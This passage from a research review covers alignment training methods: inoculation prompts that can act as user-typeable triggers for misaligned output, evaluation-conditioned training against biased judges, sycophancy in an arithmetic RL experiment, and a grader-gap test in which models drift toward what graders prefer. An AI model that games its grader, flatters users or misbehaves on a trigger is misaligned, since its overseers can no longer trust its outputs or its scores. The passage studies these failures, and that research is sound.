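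*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (O'Brien, Young and colleagues, 2026) used 64 paraphrases of its inoculation prompt to reduce this problem. It compared ordinary inoculation with a new method that taught a 120-billion-parameter model, before fine-tuning, that unsafe behaviour belonged to a context marked by a special token. The new method cut the rate of risky advice from 0.49 to 0.21, but ordinary inoculation cut it further and preserved harmless traits better. The new method's results also did not carry over reliably to models of 30 and 550 billion parameters.

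If a model misbehaves only after certain words, a user may be able to trigger the misbehavior by typing them. Africa and Holmes tested this on models trained with a version of inoculation that adds clean examples. When a user typed the old inoculation prompt, 12% to 32% of answers were misaligned in the cases where the comparison was informative. This is the same problem as unverified claims of permission, except that here training taught the model to misbehave when it sees the claim.

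Their remedy replaces the English prompt with a new token that the developer deletes before release. On extreme-sports advice, this lowered one Qwen model's rate under the typed prompt from 32% to 0.1%. The method also worked on examples of reward hacking but failed on sycophancy and harassment. Restoring the token brings the fault back, so the fault is still in the model.

### Telling the policy what kind of judge will score it

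In evaluation-conditioned training, developers keep the flawed judge but add a label to each training prompt describing how reliable or biased the feedback is. When they later use the policy, they supply a label for a better judge than any in the training data, hoping the policy will behave in ways that judge would reward.

Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, first tried this on political writing. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on responses to 3,240 pairs of prompts, with each response written from one of four viewpoints, ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. They trained one version of the model with the correct viewpoint label on each response, another with no labels, and a third with randomly shuffled labels. This stage had no reward judge, so the label described the slant of the examples.

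The researchers then gave the models an "unbiased" label that had not appeared in training and tested them on 1,350 new pairs of questions, asked from opposing sides.

| Model | Even-handed answers | Refusal measure |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.087 |
| No label | 49.8% | 0.038 |
| Shuffled labels | 49.4% | 0.035 |
| Correct labels | 64.8% | 0.005 |

Correct labels recovered a little under half of the even-handedness that training on slanted text had removed. The comparison with shuffled labels shows that the labels' content mattered, not just their presence. But a developer who wanted even-handed answers would have done better not to train the model on the slanted text at all. Harris and colleagues treat the figures as evidence of the effect's direction more than its exact size, because the grader, Claude Haiku 4.5, came from the same family as the model that wrote the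 training text.

The second experiment used reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B saw a one-digit addition problem with a user's answer and had to say whether the answer was correct. The reward depended on a number s, the judge's suggestibility, which the label stated:

| | Policy says "correct" | Policy says "incorrect" |
|---|---|---|
| The user is right | The larger of 1 and s | 0 |
| The user is wrong | s | 1 |

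In training, s ranged from 0.5 to 1.5. In use, the label said 0%, meaning a judge that gives no credit for agreeing with a mistake. Wrongly agreeing with the user was the main measure of failure:

| Model | Wrongly agreed | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.4% | 52.6% |
| No label | 47.9% | 51.5% |
| Shuffled labels | 47.6% | 48.4% |
| Correct labels | 21.6% | 73.8% |

The reward rule helps explain these numbers. If s is spread evenly over its range, its average is 1. A policy without the label then gets the same average reward for correcting a mistaken user as for agreeing, so training does not favor correction. With the label, the policy can learn to correct mistakes when s is below 1 and to agree when s is above 1. About half the training range rewarded honesty, so this is an easier test than learning honesty from a judge that always preferred flattery.

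The results also varied widely. In six of the nine runs with correct labels, the policy learned to use them, and in the other three it stayed as sycophantic as it had been at the start. The rule may have made it easy to stay sycophantic. A policy that can't tell whether the user is right, and treats both cases as equally likely, has an expected reward of 0.75 for agreeing and 0.5 for disagreeing, even at s = 0.5. Training can therefore easily get stuck on always agreeing until the policy learns to check the sum.

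The same idea might help when a developer can't avoid a blind judge. The developer would tell the policy in some training prompts that the judge can't see the system prompt and in others that it can, and would always tell the finished model that it can. The policy could then learn to write long answers for a blind judge while still keeping to 60 words for an informed one. Nobody appears to have tried this, and without at least some examples scored by an informed judge, the developer would only be guessing how the policy will generalise.

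Training a policy to adapt to its judge has a risk of its own. In a post on its alignment blog, OpenAI describes a test for whether models pursue what a grader prefers. Researchers trained two copies of a model on synthetic documents. In one set, the grader G preferred some feature f and an opposing authority D preferred its absence, and in the other set the preferences were reversed. The measure was

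grader gap = rate_f(G prefers f, D opposes f) − rate_f(G opposes f, D prefers f)

If the feature appeared in 80% of outputs in the first case and 30% in the second, the gap would be 50 points in the grader's favour. The researchers applied the test to checkpoints from an o3 training run that had no safety training, starting with neutral features of coding style. The gap in the grader's favour grew as reinforcement learning went on, even though nobody had put descriptions of the judge in the model's training prompts to produce this effect.

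Evaluation-conditioned training would deliberately strengthen this tendency and then rely on the label to direct it correctly. In the arithmetic experiment, the trained models agreed with wrong answers more often as the label described a more permissive judge. A developer would therefore have to keep users from writing the label.
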